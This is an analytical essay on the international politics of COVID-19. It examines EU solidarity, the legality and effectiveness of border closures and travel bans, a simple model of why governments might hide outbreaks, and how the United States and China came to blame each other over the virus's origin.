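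The shared market gave most members a reason to oppose export bans within the EU, because mask production was concentrated in the Czech Republic, France, Germany and Poland. The shared currency gave richer members a direct interest in keeping Italy solvent, which fits the ECB's quick reversal. The currency explains the NextGenerationEU fund less well, since Sweden and Denmark joined the fund without using the euro, and the euro crisis a decade earlier had not led to common borrowing on this scale. One difference, Fontana points out, is that the pandemic came from outside and hit every member, which made it harder to blame Italy's budget policy.

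Repeated dealings helped leaders strike bargains. They negotiated the recovery fund together with the EU's seven-year budget, so they could compensate the reluctant states with discounts. But the same governments had already been dealing with each other for decades when they ignored Italy's request. Massari's complaint about refugees suggests that a long relationship can also build up resentment.

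Fear of the EU's collapse is the hardest of these explanations to measure, but it best fits Germany's change of mind. Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, warned publicly that the outbreak threatened the future of Europe, and the April polls made his warning plausible. Germany refused common debt in early April and proposed it in mid-May, although its legal obligations had not changed. Economic self-interest could also explain the change, since German manufacturers depend on customers in Italy and Spain. Most likely, existing powers let the EU act quickly on exports and bond purchases, while fear for the EU and its economy persuaded leaders to create new powers for the recovery.

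### Was it too little, too late?

Critics have a strong case on medical supplies. By 30 June 2020, members had ordered about 5.5 million masks through the EU's joint contracts, while one member state had ordered 3.4 billion by itself. Manufacturers outside the EU supplied most of the masks members used. The EU had set aside about €4.5 billion for health measures but had not yet paid out most of it.

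In a poll that autumn, 55 per cent of Italians still called the EU's support inadequate, although the share who wanted to stay in the EU had risen from 44 per cent in April to 56 per cent. Views differed by party, and 79 per cent of voters for the Eurosceptic League found the support inadequate.

The Commission's defenders reply that citizens expected it to use powers that governments had never given it. *International and European Emergency Assistance to EU Member States* also argues that European solidarity survived the spring of 2020, though it came late and mostly from one government to another. This defence excuses the Commission more than the member states, which had masks and the power to send them.

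The EU's financial repair was more successful. Italian trust in the EU rose from 28 per cent in summer 2020, the lowest of any member, to 44 per cent in early 2021, according to Euronews' *European trust in EU hits highest levels in more than a decade* (2021). The recovery fund does not explain the whole increase, because trust rose in 23 member states over the same months. But the gain lasted. *Italians trust EU institutions more than their own government* (La Rocca, 2025) reported that 49 per cent of Italians trusted the EU in spring 2025, compared with 34 per cent who trusted their own government.

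### What is left in 2026

Most of the financial instruments were temporary. The ECB stopped expanding its pandemic bond holdings in March 2022, and SURE stopped lending at the end of that year. Governments had until 31 August 2026 to meet their last targets under the main part of NextGenerationEU, and the Commission must make its final payments by the end of December. Repayment of the common debt will continue until 2058. Leaders presented NextGenerationEU as a one-off, but they have since borrowed jointly again, including for a €150 billion programme of defence loans in 2025.

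The health instruments are permanent but largely untested. The EU has kept the rescEU stockpiles, and in 2021 it created an authority, HERA, to secure medical supplies for emergencies. Euronews (2024) reported that in September EU auditors examined the bloc's disease-control and medicines agencies and found it too early to say whether their reforms would prepare them for another health emergency.

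## Did uncoordinated border closures break the rules, and did they work?

The new controls inside the Schengen area were a small part of a worldwide rush to close borders. In *COVID Border Accountability Project, a hand-coded global database of border closures*, Shiraef, Hirst and colleagues (2021) used government documents to record 1,312 closures in 246 countries and territories in 2020. They counted only bans on entry, not quarantine rules or travel advice. North Korea acted first, on 22 January, and new closures peaked at 299 just after WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March.

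Many closures barred only some travellers, such as those coming from China. In the database, a complete closure is one that kept out all foreigners by air, land and sea, with limited exceptions. The number of complete closures in force peaked at 154 and stayed above 130 from April to June, according to *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* by Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues (2022). The number had fallen to 50 by December.

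Governments restricted travel against WHO's advice. When WHO's emergency committee met on 30 January, it knew of 83 cases in 18 countries outside China and thought that countries could still stop the virus by finding and isolating cases. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) did "not recommend any travel or trade restriction". By mid-February, nearly every state in the Asia-Pacific region had restricted travel from high-risk areas. All 194 WHO members eventually adopted some form of restriction, according to Grépin, Marion and colleagues.

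### The dispute over Article 43

Sixteen scholars of global health law argued in the medical journal *The Lancet* in February 2020 that many of the restrictions on China broke the International Health Regulations (IHR). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2020) republished an edited version under a blunter headline, *Travel restrictions against China break international law*.

Article 43 lets states go further than WHO advises only under certain conditions, and the scholars thought that many governments had failed to meet them. They argued that neither science nor WHO supported many of the bans, and that governments had less restrictive options, such as surveillance and entry and exit screening. They also warned that travel restrictions stigmatise whole populations and disproportionately harm the most vulnerable people. At least two thirds of the countries with restrictions had also not reported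 them to WHO.

In June, the lawyer Caroline Foster replied on the blog EJIL: Talk! that the scholars' conclusion "cannot be correct". Her post, *Justified Border Closures do not violate the International Health Regulations 2005*, pointed out that Article 43 clearly allows, in appropriate circumstances, stricter measures than WHO recommends. Other lawyers took the middle position that a ban's legality depends on how the government designs it and what else the government could do. A small country that cannot test or quarantine arrivals has fewer alternatives to closing its border.

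A chapter in the book *VULNERABLE* defended the closures more boldly, arguing that nobody had anticipated total border closures when the IHR were written, so the parties may never have intended to prevent them. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 43, which expressly covers refusing entry to travellers.

In *Revisiting the Legality of Travel Restrictions under International Law during COVID-19* (2022), Forman and Habibi, two of the 16 scholars, argued that a government must assess the risk before it closes a border, and must turn to information from WHO and similar bodies if the science is insufficient. But WHO's advice kept changing. In July 2020 it began urging caution about lifting restrictions, and in December it accepted restrictions that were proportionate to the risk. By July 2021 it was advising countries that could not cope with new variants to impose stricter limits for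 a time. Welsh, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, concludes that the early travel advice was wrong for this virus and that reversing it damaged WHO's credibility.

The failure to report restrictions is the clearest breach, because the 48-hour deadline leaves little to interpretation. The legality of the closures themselves is much harder to judge. The earliest closures had the best chance of working but the weakest legal basis, since governments had almost no evidence about the new virus and WHO had advised against restrictions.

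### What the Wuhan travel ban achieved

On 23 January 2020 China stopped travel out of Wuhan. *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) estimates the effect of the ban by simulating the epidemic with and without it. The model divides the world into more than 3,200 areas around airports and other transport hubs, and moves simulated travellers between them according to real data on flights and ground travel.

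Researchers found that the Wuhan travel ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in China by only about three days, because infected people had already reached many other cities. At first it helped other countries more, cutting the cases they imported from mainland China by 77 per cent in early February, but these cases began to rise again within two to three weeks. About 86 per cent of them had come from Wuhan before the ban. Afterwards, the main sources were Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen.

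Such a large cut in travel delayed the spread so little because the epidemic was growing exponentially. If a country cuts travel from an infected region by 90 per cent, only a tenth as many infected people arrive. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that infections were doubling every 4.2 days. At that rate, the number of infected people in the region grows tenfold in about 14 days (3.3 doublings), and as many of them then arrive as before the cut.

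Travel limits worked far better in the model when transmission also fell. With a 90 per cent cut in travel to and from mainland China and no other change, other countries would still have detected 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. If isolation of the sick and more careful behaviour had also reduced transmission by a quarter, they would have detected 5 a day.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, calculated that without the Wuhan travel ban China would have had 118 per cent more cases in the following week. If cases double every 4.2 days, the ban delayed the spread by less than five days.

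Countries far from China could gain somewhat more time. The review *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a model in which restrictions on travel from China delayed the arrival of infected people by 11 days in Africa and 9 in South America.

### Did closing national borders slow the virus?

Closing a border can stop most imported cases. *Should international borders re-open?* estimated that Australia's travel bans cut imported cases by about 88 per cent between January and June 2020. How much this helps depends on how widely the virus is already spreading inside the country. If a country has 1,000 new infections a day and 10 of them are in arriving travellers, a perfect closure removes 1 per cent of the total, but the same closure can prevent an epidemic in a country with no local infections.

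Imported cases mattered less as the pandemic went on. A modelling study by Russell and colleagues, cited by Forman and Habibi, estimated that imports probably made up more than 10 per cent of new infections in many countries in May 2020 but far less by September. Many governments also acted too late. *Impact of travel ban implementation on COVID-19 spread* reports that Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong each recorded cases from Europe two weeks before restricting travel from there.

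Two large studies used data on actual closures and reached different conclusions. Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues (2023), in *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission*, examined 166 countries from January to early June 2020. They compared the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) before and after each closure. Of the 103 complete border closures they could analyse, 41 were followed by slower spread, 28 by faster spread and 34 by no clear change. Countries that closed their borders after 21 March had the worst results.

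Travel bans targeting particular countries, in force by 5 February, did not slow the pandemic worldwide. The wave of total border closures around 19 March coincided with a drop of about 0.6 in the global reproduction number. Steven Hoffman, one of the researchers behind these findings, had signed the *Lancet* statement against travel restrictions, so the finding that some closures helped is unlikely to reflect a bias towards closures.

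Shiraef and colleagues found no such benefit. They used weekly data up to April 2021 to compare countries that introduced a closure with similar countries that had not, and followed each for five weeks. New cases did not fall after complete or partial closures, even on islands, but did fall after domestic lockdowns.

The studies measured spread differently and covered different periods, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both also had to deal with governments closing borders, schools and workplaces within days of each other. Poirier and colleagues checked whether other restrictions explained their result, but accepted that nobody can fully separate the effects, partly because a closed border warns people to be careful. Burns and colleagues, whose review of 62 studies Forman and Habibi also cite, found delays of up to 85 days but considered the evidence weak. Most likely, early, broad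 closures slowed the virus for a while, but most governments closed their borders too late to gain much.

### The islands that kept the virus out

Some Pacific islands delayed widespread infection for more than a year. The Marshall Islands closed its borders on 24 January 2020, six days before WHO declared an international emergency, and had its first case in August 2022, according to *Multi-country case study on school health policy and its implementation*. The Northern Mariana Islands, a US territory of about 47,000 people, avoided widespread infection until October 2021. By then most residents had been able to get vaccinated, and the territory had recorded only 14 deaths by the end of that year, according to *How the Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands stalled COVID-19*.

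These cases do not necessarily contradict the null result for islands, because five weeks may be too short to distinguish an island that would stay free of the virus for two years from one that the virus had not reached yet.

The delay was valuable because health officials used it to set up testing, vaccinate much of the population and obtain new treatments before the islands' first big outbreaks, as *COVID-19 in the US-affiliated Pacific Islands* describes. Oceania as a whole had the lowest excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) of any region between January 2020 and September 2022, according to research cited in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*.

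Few countries could have copied the border policies of remote islands. These islands have no land borders and receive few flights, so their governments can quarantine nearly everyone who arrives. Germany and Mexico could not have done this without stopping the lorries that supply their shops and factories.

### Would coordination have helped?

None of these studies compares coordinated closures with uncoordinated ones, so the evidence on whether governments did worse by acting alone is indirect.

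Some research suggests that a lack of coordination made travel bans less effective. If a country bans travellers from one infected region, the virus can still arrive through a third country that has no ban. Poirier and colleagues found that targeted bans worked better the more of the world's population they covered. The share of known cases they covered mattered much less, perhaps because governments did not know where the virus was. *Tracing and analysis of 288 early SARS-CoV-2 infections outside China* estimated that countries had detected only 36 per cent of their imported cases by mid-February.

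Governments also had motives other than health. Shiraef and colleagues noticed that many copied each other's closures and a few retaliated against countries that had barred their citizens. Sudden announcements sent people rushing home, which may be one reason infections sped up after some closures. Other people could not get home, and migrant workers were stranded without jobs or assistance.

But coordination would have helped only if governments had coordinated on the right policy. WHO was the obvious coordinator in January 2020, and it advised against restrictions. If the Marshall Islands had followed that advice, it would probably have had its first outbreak before there was a vaccine. Governments could still have agreed on notice periods, common quarantine rules and dates for reviewing each ban, which would have reduced the harm to travellers whether or not the closures slowed the virus.

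### Why a country might hide an outbreak

Even a ban that slows a virus can make governments less willing to report later outbreaks, because they learn that reporting can lead to economic losses. Forman and Habibi cite estimates that Peru lost about $700 million after a cholera outbreak in 1991, when other countries restricted its exports, and that reporting plague in Surat in 1994 cost India more than $2 billion. Some of those losses would probably have occurred anyway, but they helped persuade governments to revise the IHR.

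Suppose a government has found an outbreak and must decide whether to disclose it. Let *r* be the cost of disclosing, *d* the chance that others find out if it hides the outbreak, *h* the extra cost of being caught, and *s* the harm it suffers from letting the disease spread unchecked. If it reports, it pays *r*. If it hides the outbreak, it suffers *s* and also risks paying *r* + *h*. If it cares only about its own costs, it discloses only if

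*r* < *d*(*r* + *h*) + *s*

Suppose *r* = 10, *h* = 10 and *s* = 2, perhaps in billions of dollars, and *d* = 0.3. Hiding the outbreak costs 0.3 × 20 + 2 = 8 on average and reporting it costs 10, so the government hides it. If other countries promise milder restrictions and *r* falls to 5, hiding costs 0.3 × 15 + 2 = 6.5 on average and reporting costs 5, so the government reports the outbreak.

A higher chance of discovery could also change the country's decision. With *r* still at 10, hiding costs more than reporting once that chance exceeds 40 per cent, so foreign laboratories and local journalists can make a difference. Compensation can too, since a payment of 3 to countries that report would reduce the cost of reporting to 7, below the 8 that hiding costs. According to Forman and Habibi, the IHR arguably already require states that impose travel restrictions to support the economies they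 harm.

In practice, officials rarely know these numbers, and a local official who fears dismissal may hide an outbreak that the national government would have reported. Still, the inequality shows why restraint in imposing bans is a collective action problem. The government that imposes a ban gets any protection that results, while every country bears the risk that the next outbreak will go unreported.

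### The Omicron bans

On 25 November 2021 South African scientists reported a new variant, which WHO named Omicron the next day. Governments began banning travel from southern Africa within hours, and more than 30 had done so within days. South Africa's government said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

The bans achieved little. Omicron was already in Europe before the South African scientists detected it, and Poirier and colleagues note that the restrictions did not prevent its rapid spread around the world. WHO opposed the bans from the start, and in January 2022 its emergency committee urged governments to lift them.

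South Africa faced a high *r*, but *d* was also high because laboratories elsewhere would soon have found the variant. If *d* is 0.9 and the other numbers match the first example, a government can expect to lose 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20 by hiding the variant, twice as much as by reporting it. A government in that position should report even if it expects travel bans.

The bans are more likely to discourage countries from looking for variants in the first place. A government that does not sequence virus samples has nothing to hide, so it faces no extra penalty if another country finds the variant, which makes *h* roughly zero. With *d* back at 0.3, the expected loss from not looking is 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5, half the loss from finding and reporting the variant.

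Forman and Habibi expect the Omicron bans to discourage other countries from reporting new variants or diseases. They do not name a country that has withheld such a report because of the bans, though a government that successfully hid a variant or disease would leave little evidence.

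## How did the United States and China come to blame each other?

In December 2019, officials in Wuhan had to decide whether to disclose an outbreak and accept the consequences, a choice South Africa would also face over Omicron two years later. The Wuhan officials disclosed part of what they knew and suppressed the rest, which gave the United States a legitimate grievance. But the US government then wasted most of February 2020, so both sides had failures of their own to explain when they began accusing each other in March.

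### What China held back

By 27 December a commercial laboratory in Guangzhou had found a new coronavirus in a Wuhan patient's sample, according to *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which draws on a book by the political scientist Dali Yang. After SARS, China had built a reporting network that let hospitals alert Beijing directly, but Yang told Peaple that nobody used it for the first cases (*Dali Yang*, 2024). George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), learned of the outbreak from social media late on 30 December.

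The next day Wuhan's health commission disclosed 27 cases of viral pneumonia but did not mention a new coronavirus. On 1 January the city's police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers" for linking the outbreak to SARS, and national television broadcast the news. Police also reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned his colleagues.

Investigators' definition of a case helped to hide human-to-human spread. They counted only pneumonia patients who had been exposed to the Huanan Seafood Market, and those patients' families, so the official figures could hardly show the virus spreading through the city. Yet the first three patients in a cluster that one doctor reported on 29 December were a family with no known connection to the market. Yang says some experts feared that a wider definition would mean too many tests during the flu season. On 9 January a Wuhan hospital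 entered two more cases in the national reporting system, which confirmed receipt, but the cases then disappeared.

On 14 January the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that they faced "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". The memo of the meeting described human-to-human transmission as possible and told every region to prepare for a pandemic, according to Associated Press's *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*. The commission then sent out 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed". On 15 January a senior China CDC official told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. On 20 January Xi Jinping made his first public comments on the outbreak, and the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on television that the virus passed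 between people. More than 3,000 people had caught it in the six days since the teleconference.

Some experts defend the delay. Ray Yip, who once ran the US CDC's office in China, told the Associated Press that officials "may not have said the right thing, but they were doing the right thing". They were distributing test kits and opening fever clinics during the delay, and a false alarm could have damaged public trust in them. But by one estimate, acting a week earlier would have cut cases by up to two thirds. That estimate assumes travel restrictions and social distancing as well as a warning, so a warning alone would probably have achieved less.

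China also kept information from other countries. The National Health Commission barred laboratories from publishing on the virus without permission, which delayed the release of its genome by more than a week. WHO then waited at least two more weeks for detailed data on patients, according to the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). In a recording of an internal meeting, WHO's representative in China complained that officials were "giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. WHO praised China in public, probably to encourage it to share more data.

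WHO officials thought China was technically meeting its legal obligations. That seems generous, because a state must keep sharing details after its first notice. But the recordings contradict Trump's later charge that WHO had colluded with China, since WHO itself lacked information.

Foreign experts had trouble getting into China. Voice of America's *China Still Not Sharing Coronavirus Information, Experts Say* reported that the US CDC had been offering to send a team since early January and that Beijing had still not accepted in mid-February. WHO sent a small team to Wuhan in January, and later that month Xi promised its director-general that a larger international team could come. Three WHO experts reached Beijing to prepare the visit, but four days later nobody had announced when the others would follow, Malaysiakini reported. The joint mission began on 16 February and included two American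 government scientists.

Yang stresses that local disease-control centres answer to local governments, and Wuhan's leaders wanted no bad news before the city's annual political meetings in January. Because these leaders withheld suspected cases, national experts thought the outbreak was limited. An essay in Think Global Health puts more of the blame on Xi, who secretly took charge on 7 January. It is still unclear whether local officials failed to report cases between 5 and 17 January or national officials failed to record them. But Beijing was responsible for the public silence after 14 January, because the National Health Commission knew enough by then to order a nationwide response.

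China's delegates later told WHO's board that critics were unfairly judging China's actions from when it was still "understanding the unknown", according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. They pointed out that other countries had reported only seven cases when China locked down Wuhan.

### The American February

The US government reacted quickly at first. Lawrence records that the health secretary declared a public health emergency on the day of Trump's travel ban. At a WHO briefing on 4 February, officials reported more than 12,000 cases in China and only 176 elsewhere. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021) called this a clear signal to any country with even a handful of cases, but most governments ignored it.

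For most of February, US health officials had little idea where the virus was spreading because they could not test enough people. The US CDC designed its own test and sent kits to public laboratories early that month, although its staff knew that the kits had a high failure rate, according to NPR's *CDC Report*. Many laboratories could not get the kits to work and had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal auditor, later traced the failure to weak controls at the CDC. Until 29 February, regulators required other laboratories to get approval before using their own tests.

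Trump knew the disease was serious. In early February he told the journalist Bob Woodward that it was deadlier than "even your strenuous flus", yet on 26 February he told reporters that it was like flu and that American cases would fall to zero. "I wanted to always play it down," he told Woodward in March, because he did not want to create a panic, according to DW. Chinese officials may well have had the same motive in January.

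Health Policy Watch reported that the panel called February "a lost month" for the whole world, so the American failure was a common one. China's secrecy still did some damage that month. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US CDC, complained that outside experts lacked "very basic information". But it was clear without more Chinese data that the United States needed a working test.

### From thanks to accusations

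On 24 January, nine days after signing the trade deal, Trump tweeted that the United States greatly appreciated China's "efforts and transparency", and thanked Xi. He wanted China to keep its promise to buy American goods, which gave him a reason to be polite.

The two governments were already fighting over journalists. On 18 February the State Department classed five Chinese state media organisations as foreign missions, which subjected them to rules like those for embassies. China expelled three *Wall Street Journal* reporters the next day, citing an opinion article's headline that called China the "real sick man of Asia". On 2 March Washington limited four of the outlets to 100 Chinese staff in total, down from about 160. Beijing responded on 17 March by expelling at least 13 American journalists from the *Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The expulsions removed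 some of the most experienced foreign reporters in China when other countries most needed independent news from there.

The argument over the virus escalated in early March 2020. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo was calling it the "Wuhan virus" by 6 March. On 11 March Trump's national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, said that a cover-up in Wuhan had probably delayed the world's response by two months. The next day Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, tweeted that "it might be US army who brought the epidemic to Wuhan." He was alluding to the Military World Games, which American service members had attended in Wuhan in October 2019. Chinese officials also suggested that the virus might have come from Fort Detrick, a US Army research site in Maryland. Reuters's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) notes that there is no evidence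 for either claim.

The State Department summoned the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai, on 13 March. Cui had earlier called such theories "crazy" and repeated that view later in March, so Zhao did not speak for every Chinese diplomat. On 16 March Trump tweeted about industries hurt by "the Chinese Virus".

Trump said he used the name "Chinese virus" because China had falsely accused American soldiers of bringing the virus to Wuhan. Zhao said in April that his tweets were a reaction to American politicians who had stigmatised China. The dates partly support both explanations, since Trump's tweet came after Zhao's, and Pompeo had used "Wuhan virus" before either man's tweets.

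Trump dropped the phrase for a while in late March. After a call with Xi on 27 March, he tweeted that they were "working closely together" and added "Much respect!" The truce lasted a few weeks. On 30 April a reporter asked Trump whether he had seen anything that gave him a high degree of confidence that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and he said "Yes, I have." Pompeo claimed on 3 May that there was "enormous evidence" for it, but neither man produced any. American intelligence agencies had said on 30 April that they were still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. Inquiries since have not settled the question.

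### What each side gained at home

By late April, six months before the presidential election, more than 60,000 Americans had died and unemployment was rising towards 15 per cent. Neither Donald Trump nor Joe Biden had much to gain by defending cooperation with Beijing. A Republican consultant's memo to Senate candidates, obtained by Politico, advised: "Don't defend Trump, other than the China Travel Ban — attack China." Biden's campaign ran an advertisement saying that Trump had "rolled over for the Chinese".

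American voters were receptive to blaming China. In March 2020, 66 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had an unfavourable view of China, according to Associated Press's *China Delayed Releasing Coronavirus Info, Frustrating WHO*. Pew's figure was 47 per cent in 2018, 60 per cent in 2019 and 73 per cent in July 2020, so half of the 26-point rise came before the pandemic. In the July survey, 78 per cent put a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the global spread on China's initial handling of the outbreak.

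China's leaders did not face an election, but the party's claim to rule rests heavily on competence. Li Wenliang's death from COVID-19 on 7 February caused an extraordinary burst of public anger online because people realised they could have heard his warning weeks earlier. Prominent critics blamed Xi's concentration of power. Suisheng Zhao, a political scientist at the University of Denver, wrote in East Asia Forum that Beijing silenced them and fired local officials. He argues that it grew more aggressive in blaming foreigners once it had contained the virus at home. By then the mounting death toll in the United States also made China's record look good. In a survey of nearly 20,000 people in China in April 2020, Cary Wu and colleagues at York University in Canada found that 98 per cent trusted the national government. People in a police state may not answer such questions candidly, but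 the party seems to have recovered well from the public anger of February.

Blaming China probably did not help Trump as much. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2020 US Presidential Election* (Baccini, Brodeur and Weymouth, 2021) found that he lost more support in counties with more cases, and calculated that he would probably have won with 5 per cent fewer cases. Attacking China did not prevent the pandemic from hurting him politically, though he might have done even worse otherwise.

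The evidence that Trump's language hurt Asian Americans is stronger. Hswen and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 700,000 tweets from 9 to 23 March 2020 and found anti-Asian sentiment with about half of the "#chinesevirus" hashtags, compared with a fifth of the "#covid19" ones. People who were already hostile may simply have preferred the first hashtag. *Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?* (Cao, Lindo and Zhong, 2022) partly addresses this problem by comparing counties. Anti-Asian incidents jumped after Trump's first "Chinese Virus" tweets, much more so in counties that had voted for him in 2016. Fear of the disease was rising everywhere that week, so it cannot easily explain the difference between counties. However, Trump's supporters may have been reacting partly to other politicians and broadcasters who used the same phrase.

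### The secret campaign against Chinese vaccines

Some of the hostility was covert. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake social media accounts to turn people in other countries against Chinese medical aid, and later against Chinese vaccines. The operation began in spring 2020 under Trump and ended in mid-2021 under Biden.

Its first target was the Philippines, where President Rodrigo Duterte had asked Xi for early access to a vaccine and said he would not challenge China in the South China Sea. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts that posed as Filipinos and used a slogan meaning "China is the virus". A typical tweet from July 2020 read: "COVID came from China and the VACCINE also came from China, don't trust China!" In Central Asia and the Middle East, other military accounts told Muslims that the vaccines contained pork gelatin and that Islamic law might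 forbid them. Sinovac, the Chinese manufacturer, said its vaccine contained no pork.

At least six senior American diplomats objected. The military could overrule them because in 2019 Defence Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order letting commanders run such operations against China and Russia without the State Department's approval. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective." Another said the United States had not shared its vaccines well, so what remained was "to throw shade on China's".

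Facebook warned the Pentagon about the accounts in summer 2020 and later complained to Biden's National Security Council. In spring 2021, the council ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages, but some deceptive posts continued into the summer. The Pentagon later withdrew parts of Esper's order.

Nobody knows how many people the campaign discouraged from getting vaccinated. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But the campaign's accounts had only tens of thousands of followers between them, doses were scarce, and many Filipinos had distrusted vaccines since a scare over a dengue vaccine a few years earlier. The campaign may have had little effect on the vaccination rate, but its planners could not have known that, and Sinovac was the main vaccine available in the country for about a year.

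According to a US Justice Department complaint cited by Reuters, Chinese intelligence operatives, too, used networks of fake profiles to spread the Fort Detrick story.

### Did blame cause the breakdown, or did rivalry cause both?

Suisheng Zhao argued in May 2020 that the blame game was "eviscerating international cooperation". He had good examples from after mid-March, such as when the G7 ministers failed to issue a joint statement because Pompeo insisted on the name "Wuhan virus".

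Much had already gone wrong by then. China withheld patient data and kept the US CDC waiting during the same weeks that Trump was thanking Xi. France and Germany restricted mask exports in early March, though they had no quarrel with Italy. The Independent Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) similarly argues that nationalism and protectionism extended well beyond the US-China dispute.

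Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, favoured rivalry as the explanation. He wrote in *China and America are failing the pandemic test*, published by The Strategist, that relations were "already deteriorating rapidly when the virus hit", and that the 2017 American security strategy had centred on competition with great powers. The trade war, Esper's order and the rise in unfavourable opinion before 2020 all support his view. So does a CIA campaign, which Trump authorised in 2019, to turn Chinese opinion against the government.

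Rivalry only partly explains the timing. According to Think Global Health, the administration was divided in January between officials who wanted to contain China and others who still wanted to see whether engagement would change it. Trump had just signed the trade deal against the advice of the officials who favored containment. He gave them a free hand in mid-March, after accepting nationwide restrictions at home. Over the next ten months they introduced more measures against China than in the previous three years, including sanctions on officials and limits on technology firms.

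The United States and China were already rivals, so they were suspicious of each other and had policies ready to use. Failure at home probably then gave both leaders a reason to act on that suspicion and use those policies. Blame made joint action harder and the rivalry worse. During a truce that began in late March, Trump and Xi stopped insulting each other for several weeks but still did not produce a joint plan for supplies, travel or vaccines, which suggests that politeness would not have been enough to restore cooperation.

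## Why has nobody established the source to both sides' satisfaction, and how does that feed blame?

Trump and Pompeo blamed a Wuhan laboratory in spring 2020 without offering proof, and China would not open the records that might have cleared the laboratory. The situation is roughly the same in late 2026.

Researchers take two explanations seriously. The virus may have passed naturally from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species, or it may have escaped in an accident linked to research in one of Wuhan's laboratories. Chinese officials also promote a third explanation, that the virus came from abroad, perhaps on frozen food, but few scientists outside China accept it.

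### What governments asked WHO to find

WHO's mandate to look for the source came from the World Health Assembly's resolution of 19 May 2020. More than 130 countries co-sponsored it and China backed it, probably because each government could read it in its own way. The draft quoted by The Wire called for an evaluation of the international response "at the earliest appropriate moment". Xi had said the day before that a review should wait until the pandemic was under control, Devex reported. Australia had called in April for an independent inquiry, and the Australian Government's *World Health Assembly resolution on COVID-19* welcomed the text as "a clear mandate to identify the source".

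WHO's mandate covered only the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from, and its route into the human population. Governments had in effect asked WHO to investigate one of the two hypotheses. They also gave it no new powers, so it needed Beijing's consent for every visit and every set of data.

International experts reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the city closed the Huanan market. They worked with an equal number of Chinese experts, who had done most of the research beforehand and did not hand over all the raw data on the earliest patients. In their joint report in March, the two groups called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely" and introduction through frozen imports "possible", according to Fortune (2021). Tedros said the same day that the assessment had not been extensive enough. The United States, Japan, Britain and other governments criticised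 it in a joint statement.

Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories. China's deputy health minister rejected the plan as arrogant towards science.

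### The second panel

Tedros then set up a standing group of 27 experts, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). It met 52 times and published its findings in June 2025. The group concluded that "the weight of available evidence" suggests a spillover from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. According to WHO (2025), China had still not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and biosafety at the city's laboratories.

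Health Policy Watch reported that the group also lacked access to key American and German intelligence reports, so China was not the only government that withheld information. Its members did not all agree. One resigned and three asked WHO to remove their names from the report, according to Global News. But 23 of the 27 later defended the report's conclusion in the journal *Nature*. In *COVID's origins*, they wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal source, but that without more data nobody can be certain when, where or how the virus reached people.

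China's health commission replied that the group had found no new evidence and nothing to contradict the 2021 study. According to CGTN (2025), the commission said the report contained false information, blamed this on "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", and insisted that China had shared its data.

### Split agencies and confident governments

American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the source either. In August 2021 four of them and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, leaned towards an animal origin with low confidence, while the FBI leaned towards a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The Energy Department began leaning the same way as the FBI in 2023, and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. Low confidence means the information is scant, fragmentary or hard to trust, so an outsider can learn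 very little from counting the agencies on each side. The agencies did agree that China had not developed the virus as a weapon.

The two governments were much less cautious. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced a federal website on COVID-19 tests and vaccines with the White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), which presents a leak as the virus's true origin. Ten days later, in a white paper on the pandemic, China called for an investigation in the United States, arguing that the virus might have appeared there before it appeared in China.

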